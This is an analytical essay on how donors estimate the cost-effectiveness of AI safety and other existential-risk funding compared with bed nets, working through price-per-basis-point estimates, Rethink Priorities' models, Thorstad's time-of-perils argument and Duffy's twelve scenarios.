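Khorton's figure can be reconstructed from the cost of saving a life with bed nets. One basis point of extinction risk is an expected 800,000 deaths in a population of 8 billion, and $3.5 billion divided by 800,000 is about $4,400, close to that cost. Only the figures marked as prices are estimates of tractability. Linch described the $100 million to $1 billion as a gut feeling, and in at least one later attempt, an unpublished document, Thomas Kwa worked backwards from Linch's number. Several people who quote similar prices may therefore be repeating one person's intuition.

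Sempere considered ten ways to set a funding threshold. Randomised trials are impossible because nobody can create several worlds and try a different strategy in each. A fellowship could compare the applicants it barely accepted with those it barely rejected, though he thinks such natural experiments are unlikely in practice. He recommended estimating intermediate results, such as research papers or contact with policymakers, and checking projects against rough thresholds. He advised against scoring projects on a rubric because a project with twice the points may not do twice as much good. He also rejected the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives most of its money to AI work, as a benchmark, partly because it spent only about an hour on each grant.

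He then derived three thresholds. For the ambitious one, he reasoned that it would be a good outcome if existential risk funders spent all their money and brought the risk to zero. He estimated their money at $3 billion to $15 billion and the total risk at 7% to 30% over roughly the next century, which gives an average of $5.4 million per basis point of risk removed. He thought funders should be eager to back any project that costs less than this per basis point. At the other extreme, he imagined a project on the scale of a world war that took the risk from 100% to zero. It would employ 10 to 100 million people at $20,000 to $200,000 a year for 5 to 50 years. Multiplying the midpoints (on a logarithmic scale) gives about $32 trillion, or $3.2 billion per basis point. He would discard any project that cost more than roughly this per basis point.

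The remaining threshold comes closest to estimating what AI work achieves. Sempere guessed that the whole AI safety community had lowered existential risk by 0.01% to 2%, that it had 300 to 10,000 members costing $70,000 to $150,000 a year each, and that they had worked for 3 to 7 years on average. Dividing the cost by the reduction gave a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. The costs are reasonably well grounded, but the reduction is a guess that spans a factor of 200. He reasoned that the true figure had to be more than negligible and was surely below 5%. SoGive's editors added that the reduction could be higher than he thought. The method also estimates what past researchers achieved on average, while a donor needs to know what additional work would achieve. Sempere answered that a selective training programme such as MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced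 mentors, probably does at least as well as the average.

The choice of summary statistic affects the result of this calculation almost as much as the inputs do. The median price is $27 million per basis point. The mean price is about $94 billion, because the price became enormous in simulations where the community achieved almost nothing. Someone who read only that figure would reject the whole field. The mean number of basis points per million dollars is 0.136, which implies a price of about $7 million. This last summary is the right one for a donor who maximises expected value, since the donor has a fixed sum and wants to know the average reduction it buys.

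Figures in this unit are also easy to get wrong. Sempere reports that the 2023 model's default settings imply a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, and converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so the price is $133 million to $333 million per basis point. If the 0.6% is a relative reduction, which is the kind the 2023 model uses, it is only 6 basis points when the risk is 10%, and the price is $1.3 billion to $3.3 billion, about 800 times Sempere's figure. There was similar confusion about a model of reforming powerful government institutions. One reader interpreted it as implying about 1 basis point per billion dollars. Its makers replied that the spending was a single $100 million grant, so the figure was 100 basis points per billion. They also asked readers to be very skeptical of it.

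### Starting from the cost of a solution

Michael Dickens, who made the 2016 spreadsheet, took another approach in a model he published in March 2026. He started from the total cost of solving AI alignment, which he defined as getting a superintelligent AI to pursue any goal without killing everyone. He put the cost between $1 billion and $1 trillion, with a 75% chance that it is above about $32 billion, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. A companion model estimates total past and future spending, and the probability of success is the chance that this spending exceeds the cost. It came out at 12%. Dickens would have guessed perhaps 20%, but he did not change his inputs.

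Dickens assumed that a dollar's value is inversely proportional to the cost of solving the problem. If alignment costs $100 billion, a million dollars buys one hundred-thousandth of a solution. He wanted to compare general alignment work with work on making an aligned AI treat animals well, on which almost nobody has spent anything. He guessed that the animal problem is 3 to 30 times cheaper to solve, and that early money there attracts more, which multiplies its effect by 1 to 10. In the model, a dollar makes 1.7 times as much progress on the animal problem as on alignment, with a 90% interval from 0.22 to 5.1. Counting only the improvement in animal welfare, a dollar on the animal problem does 2.7 times as much good as a dollar on alignment. If early money attracts no more, a dollar on alignment does 1.5 times as much good for animals as a dollar on the animal problem.

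The total cost cancels out of both comparisons, so errors in Dickens's estimate of it don't affect them. A comparison between AI work and bed nets does depend on the total cost. If every order of magnitude within each half of his range is equally likely, his inputs imply that total spending of about $5.2 billion gives a 12% chance of solving alignment. Another $1 billion raises that chance to 13.3%, an increase of roughly 125 basis points. If someone is certain to build a superintelligence, and it kills everyone unless alignment is solved, all 125 count as reduced extinction risk. The cost is then about $8 million per basis point, not far from the low end of Sempere's prices.

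The agreement means little, because the result depends on the minimum of the range of possible costs for a solution. If that minimum were $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the next billion would raise spending to only $6.2 billion and would not reduce the risk. Dickens's approach also covers only research that solves the technical problem. He thinks campaigning to pause AI development is a better use of money than more alignment research, and a pause would lower the risk without bringing spending any closer to the cost of a solution.

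### The AI fund in the 2026 model

The 2026 model rates Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund, which pays for several kinds of work. Rethink Priorities builds a framework for each fund, asks for data where it can, and otherwise relies on existing research and expert opinion. It then combines estimates for the activities it expects the fund to support, and simulates the results thousands to millions of times. The methodology gives no figure for the share of AI risk the fund removes. Rethink Priorities says the model's uncertain assumptions include how much specific projects can reduce risk.

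In Rethink Priorities' worked example, the AI fund scores about a tenth as high as the biosecurity fund. If the modellers divide extinction risk roughly as Ord or the tournament's experts did, with AI at about three times engineered pandemics, the scores imply that they think a dollar to the biosecurity fund removes roughly thirty times as large a share of its risk as a dollar to the AI fund does. There may be good reasons for such a gap. AI safety already receives much more money from other donors, and a chance of backfire would lower the AI fund's net figure. But a thirtyfold ratio is a strong claim, and a donor who disagreed with it would want to see the estimate for each fund.

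The model also needs an estimate of how quickly returns fall. Rethink Priorities draws a curve for each fund from its own assessments, outside experts and the fund's managers, and publishes the curves as multipliers. A multiplier of 1.0 means the next dollar is as effective as the first, and 0.5 means it is half as effective. A fund whose multiplier reaches zero gets no more money.

There is little experience on which to base the AI fund's curve. The fund raised $20 million and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* page. One of the model's $2 million steps is nearly a fifth of that spending, and ten steps would match everything the fund had raised, so the estimate for the tenth step is a forecast about grants nobody has yet proposed. Most outsiders cannot check the forecast against the record,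 because Longview shares its report on past grants only with potential donors of more than $100,000. Rethink Priorities partly allows for these problems by holding back some of the money when the recommended amount is several times a fund's current budget, and paying it out as opportunities appear.

The same fall in the multiplier can have different causes. Suppose a fund's first grants have a 10% chance of success and no chance of harm. Its later grants might have a 5% chance of success, or they might keep the 10% chance and add a 5% chance of an equally large harm. The multiplier is 0.5 in both cases, and Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the model does not distinguish between them. Rethink Priorities also notes that one bad project can damage others, especially in policy work, where many groups lobby the same governments. This concern is strongest for AI, and the model does not fully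 capture it.

### Whether AI safety work has helped so far

Sempere counted only the good that the AI safety community has done, and in Dickens's model, alignment spending cannot raise the risk of extinction. But in the discussion under Rethink Priorities' launch announcement, a reader cited whether AI risk work has so far done good or harm as an example of a basic question that people still hotly debate.

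The argument that AI safety work does harm is mostly that it draws attention to AI and speeds up its development. People who warn that AI could become powerful enough to destroy humanity are also advertising its power. Sempere notes that the rationality community, a movement that overlaps with effective altruism and worried early about AI, was involved in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that their success attracted less scrupulous imitators. If this made powerful systems arrive several years earlier, it left less time to make them safe. Safety techniques can also speed up AI development. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and the method then helped turn language models into popular products.

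Defenders can reply that computing power was getting cheaper anyway, and that other people would have founded such companies a little later and might have cared less about the danger. On this view, the community changed who was in the lead and what they worried about, but had little effect on the timing. Sempere adds that even if drawing attention to AI was once harmful, the harm may not recur, because almost everyone now knows that AI is powerful.

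The lack of an AI catastrophe so far doesn't settle the dispute, because both sides would have expected none by now. Evidence about the steps in each argument would be more useful. Letters and investment documents from the time could show whether worries about AI risk persuaded the founders and their backers or were only added to plans they already had. The dates when rivals with no links to the safety community reached the same results would put an upper limit on how much that community sped up AI development. For particular techniques, one could check whether independent teams were about to publish the same idea. To assess the benefits, one could compare how companies with and without strong safety teams behave when a precaution is expensive, and trace which measures began with outside researchers. Comparing lobbying across places and years might show whether AI laws followed the campaigns,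 though whether the laws lowered the risk would remain a matter of judgement.

Even modest doubt on this point raises the price of reducing risk considerably. If there is a 30% chance that the community's net effect was harmful, and the harm would be as large as the benefit, the expected benefit falls by 60% and a basis point of risk reduction costs two and a half times as much. The past record is also only a partial guide to the next grant. A donor might conclude that helping to found AI companies was a mistake and still think that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has little potential for harm. The Frontier AI Fund supports research, engineering, recruitment into the field, communications and advocacy, and these could easily differ in their chances of backfiring. A donor worried about harm would therefore learn more from a separate backfire probability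 for each than from a single average for the whole fund.

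## The value of the future that survival would save

The hypothetical AI programme that removed one basis point of extinction risk saved 240 healthy life-years per $1,000, counting only people alive now. Most donors who prioritise preventing extinction also count the people who would be born later if humanity survived. Their number depends on how long humanity would last after avoiding extinction from AI, and therefore on all the other dangers it would face.

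### A constant risk in every century

Toby Ord devised the simplest model of the future's value, and Tom Adamczewski and the philosopher David Thorstad extended it. As Thorstad sets out in *High risk, low reward*, the model assumes that every century of human life has the same value, v, that humanity has the same probability of extinction, r, in every century, and that nothing of value happens after extinction.

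Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. If a century counts only when humanity reaches its end, the expected value of the future is

> v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

This is a geometric series in which each term is 1 − r times the previous one. If the risk r is 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like the present one. At 10% it is worth nine, and at 0.1% nearly a thousand.

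Now suppose a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival brings the value of this century, v, plus the value of everything after it, v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. The expected gain is therefore

> f·r × v/r = f·v

A project that removes 1% of the risk is worth the same whether r is high or low. If r is 10%, the chance of survival rises by 0.1 percentage points and survival is worth ten centuries, so the gain is a hundredth of a century. If r is 20%, the chance rises by 0.2 points, but survival is worth only five centuries because the next catastrophe is likely to come sooner, so the gain is the same.

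In the earlier example, the benefit of survival was fixed, so lowering the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 1% cut the value of the invented programme tenfold. Under the constant-risk model, the programme yields 8,000 life-years per $1,000 at either probability. A donor who uses this model therefore has no more reason to pay for preventing extinction if they become more worried about it.

That conclusion applies to the total risk from all causes. If AI accounts for only part of r, the gain is f·v multiplied by AI's share of the total. If other threats add up to 5% a century, a donor who estimates AI risk at 5% calculates a gain of half of f·v, and one who estimates it at 20% calculates four fifths, so quadrupling the AI estimate raises the project's value by only 60%.

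A project that lowers risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. One percentage point is worth a tenth of a century when the risk r is 10% and a twentieth when r is 20%.

Thorstad checks whether growth in the value of future centuries could justify reducing existential risk even if the risk is high. Suppose a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk, where r is the risk per century and v is the value of the present century. The gain is f·v/r if the value of a century rises in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, and f·v(2 − r)/r² if it rises with the square of that number. Under the second assumption, removing 10% of this century's risk is worth 4.5 present centuries at a risk of 20% per century, and 49,950 at a risk of 0.2%. Growth raises the value of risk reduction in both cases, but far more when the risk is low. Without growth,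 even a project that cut the risk by 10% in every century would be worth only five ninths of a present century at a risk of 20%.

### If the danger passes

A donor who thinks both that the risk is high and that an enormous future is at stake therefore needs another assumption, and the usual one is the time of perils. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then falls to a low level q for good. Call the value of the safe future S, which is v(1 − q)/q by the same sum as before. A project that removes a fraction f of this century's risk now gains

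> f·v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × S

The first part covers value during the dangerous period and is at most f·v. The second part is the project's reduction in this century's risk, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future. The table gives the total gain, in centuries of present value, from removing 10% of this century's risk when the later risk is 0.1% a century.

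| Length of the dangerous period | Risk of 10% a century | Risk of 20% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Never ends | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 century | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 centuries | 9.0 | 16.0 |
| 5 centuries | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| 10 centuries | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 20 centuries | 1.4 | 0.4 |

If the danger lasts one century, doubling the risk doubles the gain. As the period gets longer, a high risk starts to reduce the project's value, because humanity will probably fail to reach the safe future whatever anyone does now. The two columns are equal at about seven centuries. Thorstad gives the example of a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts one weekend, the person should spend heavily on staying alive, but if it lasts a year, they would do better to enjoy the time left.

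Many donors who worry about AI expect its most dangerous period to last decades, so for them the gain is almost proportional to the probability of catastrophe. But the later risk matters just as much. In the two-century case with a 20% risk, the gain is 160 if the later risk is 0.01% a century, 16 if it is 0.1%, and 1.6 if it is 1%. Forecasters cannot build a track record on the risk of extinction several centuries from now, so donors have little more than intuition for choosing among these rates.

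Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Pessimists think the risk is high because technology has become powerful, and future technology will be more powerful still. Ord, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, hopes that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how greater wisdom would quickly cut the risk by several orders of magnitude. World unity, for example, would make a government that now represents 5% of humanity responsible for at most twenty times as many people.

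Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that as societies grow richer, further consumption is worth less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments available, but objects that consumption drives the risk in Aschenbrenner's model, whereas the feared dangers from AI and engineered pandemics come from technology. Safety research can also create risks, as when a technology for deflecting asteroids could be used to send one towards Earth. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although each country would rather let others pay.

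Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes at 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk as a whole. A hostile AI that had taken control of Earth would probably reach settlements on Mars too.

In the discussion of a forum version of Thorstad's argument, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one participant thought that Aschenbrenner's conclusion would hold without population growth, but would still require safety research to cut risk exponentially and fast enough. That narrows the disagreement to whether safety research can do this, which people could study, though there is hardly any evidence yet for AI.

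Thorstad also sets aside the argument that matters most to AI donors, saying it is too difficult to address in the space he has. On this argument, advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the other risks. A short time of perils is plausible if the main danger is the first superintelligence and an aligned one would help to prevent later disasters. It is less plausible if many groups keep building new systems, each of which could go wrong. A single authority strong enough to stop them might itself be a permanent disaster.

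Another reply is that a donor who maximises expected value needs only to give the time of perils some credence. Suppose the donor gives 10% credence to the two-century case with a 20% risk and 90% to a constant 20% risk. The expected gain is 1.7 centuries, still 17 times the constant-risk figure. The credence would have to fall below about 0.6% before the time of perils contributed less than f·v, and lower still if the safe future were safer. Thorstad's arguments can therefore greatly reduce the value of the future and still leave it far above the constant-risk figure. Whether a small credence in a huge future should direct much money depends on attitudes to risk.

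### Varying the risk, the growth and the duration

Thorstad's formulas work in whole centuries, which is too coarse for AI. Arvo Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, part of Rethink Priorities' 2023 series, works in years and accepts any sequence of yearly risks and values. He also lets a project's effect last any length of time, which he calls its persistence. The model multiplies each year's value by the chance of surviving to the end of that year, then adds up the results. A project's value is the difference between the totals with and without it.

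In his worked example, the risk is 20% over the next hundred years, or 0.2229% a year, and then falls to 0.01% a year. The calculation stops after 10,000 years. Without the project, the future is worth 5,116.5 years like the present one. A project that halves the risk for five years raises this to 5,145.2, a gain of about 28.6 years. If the risk stayed at 0.2229% forever, the gain would be about 2.5 years, which is again f·v, or half of five years. More than nine tenths of the project's value therefore comes from the assumption that the risk will fall after the first hundred years.

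Muñoz Morán then compares the value of a project that removes one ten-thousandth of the risk under different patterns of risk and growth. The table gives his results for an effect that lasts five years. The unit is one year of the 2023 world, or about 6.8 billion healthy life-years. "Two great filters" means that a second dangerous period follows the first after a long calm. In the last column, value grows slowly, then very fast, and levels off at a cap.

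| Risk over time | Constant value | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Growth to a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Gradual decay | 0.0005 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |
| Two great filters | 0.0073 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |

With constant value, the future is worth 18 times as much under the time of perils as under a constant risk. Growth matters far more, since cubic growth under the time of perils multiplies the value by about six million. The last column also slightly weakens Thorstad's conclusion. If value rises steeply soon enough, perhaps because of AI, humanity has a fair chance of benefiting before a constant risk causes extinction, and preventing extinction becomes very valuable even without a time of perils.

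A second filter lowers the project's value by less than a fifth in this table. A second filter can also raise the value if the project's effects last long enough to help humanity through both dangers. With constant value and an effect lasting 2,000 years, the project is worth 0.38 with two filters and 0.31 with one.

Extending the effect on risk from five years to fifty multiplies the value about tenfold in almost every case. Extending it from fifty years to five hundred multiplies the value by only 2.3 in the time of perils scenario with constant value, because most of the danger has passed by then. Muñoz Morán suspects that few projects affect the risk for more than fifty years, since politics and technology change and somebody else would probably have done something similar. If another group would have taken the same step four years later, a ten-year effect might deserve credit for only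 four years. He leaves open how to count such cases. They must be common in AI safety, where several groups often work on the same technique.

The total stays finite if the yearly risk settles at some level above zero and value grows no faster than a power of time. If the risk falls to zero, or value grows exponentially without limit, the proof fails and the expected value can be infinite, which would make comparison with any other cause meaningless. The result therefore depends heavily on the lowest level that risk reaches. In the forum thread *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a reader objected that the default of 0.01% a year is too high, because it leaves humanity about one chance in 10⁴³ of surviving a further million years. Muñoz Morán answered that the same rate gives a 99% chance of surviving each century. He allowed that a much lower rate might be more realistic,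 but had no strong intuition about how risk will behave over millennia. The reader's argument is stronger, since a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and a default rate that makes this practically impossible for humans is pessimistic.

Rethink Priorities concluded from the spread of results that a donor with little confidence in any one scenario cannot be very sure of any single estimate of the value of preventing extinction.

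### The long futures of the 2023 model

By default, the 2023 model counts only the next thousand years and limits the population to what Earth can support. Users can change the cutoff. After the first thousand years, Rethink Priorities assumes that people eventually leave the solar system and settle the stars at the same constant speed in every direction.

The volume people occupy grows with the cube of the speed at which they spread and the cube of the time they have been spreading. Adding up the people in that volume each year until extinction gives a total proportional to the cube of the speed and the fourth power of the time until extinction. Doubling the speed multiplies the total by 8, and doubling the time multiplies it by 16. Doubling the number of people around each star, or the value of each life, only doubles it.

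This explains why Rethink Priorities found, when it extended the horizon, that the value of existential risk work depended largely on the speed of expansion and the time until extinction, and little on the value of individual lives. Suppose a modeller is unsure of the speed by a factor of 100 and of the time by a factor of 1,000. The total then varies by a factor of a million because of the speed and by a factor of a trillion because of the time. Rethink Priorities also found that including the possibility of fast expansion gave existential risk projects an extremely high expected value, almost regardless of how unlikely that expansion was.

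Rare, enormous futures are also why the model's averages settle only after billions of samples. Suppose most of the expected value lies in futures that turn up once in a million samples. A standard run of 150,000 samples then has a 14% chance of including one. Most runs miss them and give an average that is far too low, while a run that includes one overstates their contribution nearly sevenfold.

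The sign of the average changes between runs because some projects backfire. If one enormous future outweighs everything else in a run, the sign depends on whether the project saved or destroyed that future. The large AI project has the 30% share of backfires quoted earlier, so its average is negative in about 30% of such runs, although the project does good in expectation. With billions of samples, a run includes enough of these futures for the successes to reliably outweigh the backfires.

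A modeller could avoid much of this noise by calculating the average directly from the averages of the inputs, since the 2023 model draws them independently. But the answer would still depend on the upper end of the distribution for the time until extinction, which the modeller has to guess. Rethink Priorities says of its results in general that rare combinations of extreme values can account for much of the total, so an arbitrary limit on an input may matter a great deal. It adds that the speed of expansion and the chance of extinction in the far future may be correlated.

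### Where 10³² life-years come from

In its replies to readers of the launch announcement, Rethink Priorities explained how the 2026 model applies the time of perils assumption to the three catastrophic-risk funds. A project changes the risk now, perhaps only temporarily, and so changes the probability that civilisation survives to each later year. The model multiplies each of these changes by the value of that year. Rethink Priorities said it made this assumption because it keeps the sum over the far future manageable, and because it is common among people who work on these risks, whose field the team wanted to represent fairly. The second reason is weak for a tool that compares causes, because one thing donors want to know is how far to trust each field's view of its own importance.

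Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the risk might instead stay constant, or that dangerous periods might recur, and would like to add these possibilities. They could matter a lot, since in Muñoz Morán's calculations, replacing the time of perils with a constant risk divides the value of his five-year project by 18 if value is constant, and by about 160,000 if growth is cubic.

The last of the model's six time periods starts 500 years from now and has no end. According to Rethink Priorities, each $1 million donated to the funds that reduce extinction risk has effects in that period on the order of 10³² human life-years. The scores in its worked example imply about 10³² for the biosecurity and nuclear funds and 10³¹ for the AI fund.

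By a rough calculation, $1 million lowers extinction risk by one part in a million if removing a basis point of risk costs $100 million, the lowest cost in Linch's range. For that reduction to save 10³² life-years, survival must be worth an average of 10³⁸ life-years. Ten billion people living on Earth for a billion years would have 10¹⁹ life-years. Ten billion people around each of the Milky Way's roughly 100 billion stars, for ten billion years, would have 10³¹. The average must include futures in which humanity's descendants fill a great many galaxies or live in far greater numbers around each star. Rethink Priorities uses wide ranges for its inputs and reports that almost all the value of these funds comes from the upper tail of the results.

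The worked example gives effects after 500 years only a tenth of full weight, yet the biosecurity fund still scores about 10³¹, while GiveWell's fund scores about 20,000. That weight would have to be about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ for the two scores to be equal. The AI fund scores 5 × 10²⁵ times as high as GiveWell's, so it would still score far higher if the probability of AI catastrophe were a thousand times lower.

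The gap shrinks under a different assumption about the future. If the yearly extinction risk stayed at 0.114% forever and the population at 8 billion, survival would be worth about 7 trillion life-years. The same one-in-a-million reduction would then save 7 million life-years per $1 million. That is still about 350 times GiveWell's score, but a donor who is unsure by a factor of several hundred how much risk the money removes could reasonably prefer either option.

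### Disputes about what the totals include

When Rethink Priorities launched the 2023 model, one reader argued that its defaults undervalue long-term work by a factor of more than 10²⁰. The reader expected a technologically mature civilisation to send out probes at close to the speed of light and use the resources of dismantled stars to create far more value than biological humans could. On this view, surviving the time of perils would secure the equivalent of 10⁷⁰ happy human lives.

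A member of Rethink Priorities' staff agreed that the model underestimates the far future, but replied that users can change much of this. Users who move the cutoff can set the speed of expansion, the density of stars and the population per star, for example to a quintillion minds. The model can represent only constant or cubic growth, and it ignores the end of the universe. The reader was still worried, because Rethink Priorities planned to use the model to assess its own research projects. The 2026 model is much closer to the reader's view. A thousand years of ten billion people is 10¹³ life-years, about 10²⁵ times less than the rough calculation above implies for the future.

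Another participant doubted the figure of 10⁷⁰ lives. At about ten billion lives per century, reaching it would take 10⁶⁰ centuries, which would require an extinction risk of around 10⁻⁶⁰ per century. A larger population would shorten the time, but building one up would take a long, safe period. The first reader answered that most of the expected value lies in worlds where the long-run risk is extremely low, even if those worlds are unlikely, since a 1% chance of 10⁷⁰ lives is still 10⁶⁸ expected lives.

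That answer assumes that a future's probability falls more slowly than its size rises. Suppose the chance that the future exceeds a given size halves every time the size doubles. A future of more than 10⁷⁰ lives is then 10²⁰ times less likely than one of more than 10⁵⁰, and each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount to the expected value. If instead every order of magnitude is equally likely, the largest sizes the modeller allows contribute nearly all of the expected value. No evidence favours one of these distributions over the other, and the choice between them can change the expected value by dozens of orders of magnitude.

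The reader who complained about the factor of 10²⁰ thought existential risk work's true advantage over other work was smaller, mostly because the 2023 model leaves out the effects of health and animal projects on the far future. Saving children's lives, for example, changes population and economic growth, and growth might speed up or slow down the development of dangerous AI.

Even a tiny effect on extinction risk would far outweigh the direct benefits of bed nets. Suppose $1 million spent on nets changes the risk by a billionth as much as $1 million given to the AI fund. By the 2026 model's figures, that change is worth about 10²² life-years, compared with about 20,000 from the nets directly. If the change increases the risk, the nets do far more harm than good.

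The 2026 model leaves out such second-order effects as well. When a reader asked about the effects of hen welfare campaigns on soil animals, Rethink Priorities replied that it is deeply uncertain about the size and even the direction of these effects, and has no framework for applying them equally to all projects. For extinction, it said, it can draw on existing academic models, and people broadly agree that the end of civilisation would be bad. That is a sensible reason for leaving such effects out of a first version. But the model therefore compares the far-future effects of the AI fund with only the near-term effects of bed nets, and much of the gap of 10²⁵ comes from that mismatch.

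If a donor judges two giving options by their effect on extinction risk, the value of the future cancels out, and the comparison depends only on how much each option changes that risk per dollar. One participant in the 2023 discussion, who gave to the Long-Term Future Fund, did not know whether GiveWell's top charities raise or lower extinction risk. The participant still thought it about 90% likely that the fund's effect per dollar was less than 10¹⁰ times as large as the charities' effect.

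## Counting only the next few generations

Donors can avoid most of these disputes by leaving out the far future. If a model counts only people who live in the next century or two, survival is worth a limited number of life-years, and the value of AI work is proportional to the probability of catastrophe.

Leaving out the far future also removes nearly all the value that models including it assign to survival. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, by Hilary Greaves and Christian Tarsney, takes 10¹⁶ expected future lives as a typical low estimate and puts about 10⁸ of them in the next hundred years, which is 0.000001% of the total. The 10⁸ looks too low, since more than 100 million children are born every year, but even ten billion births over the century would be only 0.0001% of the total.

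Some modellers accept this loss because they want a case that more people can agree with. Rethink Priorities saw the appeal of using only premises people are confident about. If preventing extinction beat every other cause even when counting only the next few generations, nobody would need to argue about how fast humanity will settle the stars. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley give a political reason in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). Many voters do not believe that the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss. A government that acted on that belief would have to cut pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in risk, and would soon lose its voters' support.

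### Duffy's twelve scenarios

Laura Duffy tested the idea for Rethink Priorities in 2023. She gave equal value to everyone who will live in the next 120 to 180 years and none to anyone later. She based the range on her own family. She was in her early twenties and expected any grandchildren to die in about 120 years and any great-great-grandchildren in about 180. She assumed population and quality of life would stay at present levels or rise slightly.

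She then compared five ways to spend $100 million: a project to reduce existential risk, the Against Malaria Foundation's bed nets, campaigns against caged hens, and two projects for farmed shrimp. One shrimp project stuns the animals before slaughter so they do not die slowly in ice slurry. The other, a hypothetical project, would reduce harmful ammonia in their water.

The existential risk project could concern AI or any other threat. Because nobody knows how well such projects work, Duffy described twelve scenarios. Each includes a chance that the project affects the risk at all, a chance that the effect is good, and a range for how much risk a success removes. A backfire adds 10% to 60% of the risk that a success would remove, or up to 100% of it in the scenarios where the project has only a 20% chance of any effect.

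| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Basis points removed per $1 billion, if it succeeds | Expected basis points per $1 billion | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5 to 5 | 0.15 | 13 |
| 2 | 20% | 55% | 1 to 10 | 0.3 | 47 |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.5 to 5 | 0.8 | 88 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5 to 5 | 1.6 | 188 |
| 5 | 90% | 55% | 1 to 10 | 1.5 | 200 |
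| 6 | 90% | 90% | 1 to 10 | 3.2 | 374 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5 to 15 | 7.2 | 844 |
| 8 | 90% | 55% | 5 to 15 | 3.5 | 422 |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 50 to 150 | 6.9 | 806 |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 50 to 150 | 72 | 8,525 |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 500 to 1,000 | 567 | 67,125 |
| 12 | 20% | 55% | 500 to 1,000 | 55 | 6,320 |

In Scenario 5, if 1 to 10 is a 90% range with a long upper tail, a success removes about 4 basis points per $1 billion on average, and a backfire adds about 28% of that. The expected reduction is then 0.9 × (0.55 × 4 − 0.45 × 0.28 × 4), or about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion.

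Duffy graded the scenarios by counting how many assumptions favoured existential risk work. She called scenarios 1 and 2 extremely plausible, 3 to 5 plausible, 6 to 9 possible, and 10 to 12 implausible. She thought removing 50 or more basis points of risk per $1 billion was more than researchers in the field usually suggest.

That is a weak test, because the researchers' figures are mostly guesses and not independent of one another. One earlier estimate Duffy cites, from Eli Lifland's *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, is that reducing such risks costs $125 to $1,250 per present life saved. At 800,000 expected deaths per basis point, that is $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, the same range as Linch's gut feeling. But Sempere's median price for AI safety research implies 37 basis points per $1 billion, well above anything Duffy thought possible.

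### The 1.5 basis point threshold

Duffy concluded that an existential risk project has to remove more than about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion to be ten times as cost-effective as bed nets. Her results allow a reader to reconstruct the calculation:

1. Removing 1.5 basis points for $1 billion means that each $1,000 lowers the chance of extinction by 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.
2. Dividing her DALY figures by her risk reductions gives, for most scenarios, about 1.2 trillion healthy life-years lost if humanity dies out. That equals 8 billion people for 150 years, the middle of her time range.
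3. Multiplying the two gives 180 healthy life-years per $1,000.
4. Duffy estimated that the nets avert 19.1 DALYs per $1,000, so the project is 9.4 times as good.

By this arithmetic, being exactly ten times as good as the nets requires removing 1.6 basis points of risk. In Duffy's simulation, scenarios 4 and 5 were 9.8 and 10.5 times as good as the nets. Scenario 5 removes slightly less risk than scenario 4, so its higher score is probably simulation noise.

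She chose ten times because she treats any two projects within a factor of ten as too close to call. That margin is sensible for such rough estimates, but a donor who only wants the higher expected value can accept a much lower threshold. The project equals the nets at about 0.16 basis points per $1 billion, or roughly $6 billion per basis point, and only the first of the twelve scenarios falls short of that. In scenarios 6 to 9, the project is 20 to 44 times as cost-effective as the nets. Rethink Priorities was therefore a little too cautious in summarising the study as showing that plausible existential risk projects are likely no more than ten times as cost-effective as global health work.

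Duffy's scenarios specify the absolute drop in risk without a starting probability of catastrophe, so a donor who starts from an estimate of AI risk has to work out what share of it the drop represents. A drop of 1.5 basis points is 0.15% of the risk if AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, and almost 4% if the chance is 0.38%, the superforecasters' median for 2100. It is debatable whether $1 billion could achieve the first reduction, and the second would be much harder.

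The threshold also depends on when the catastrophe would come. Using the figure of 1.2 trillion life-years in effect assumes that everybody dies at the start of the period. If extinction came halfway through, preventing it would save about half as many years, and the project would have to remove about 3 basis points of risk per $1 billion. Duffy says she simplified the timing of risk reduction. A donor who counts only people already alive, at an average of 30 remaining healthy years each, would need a reduction of about 8 basis points per $1 billion.

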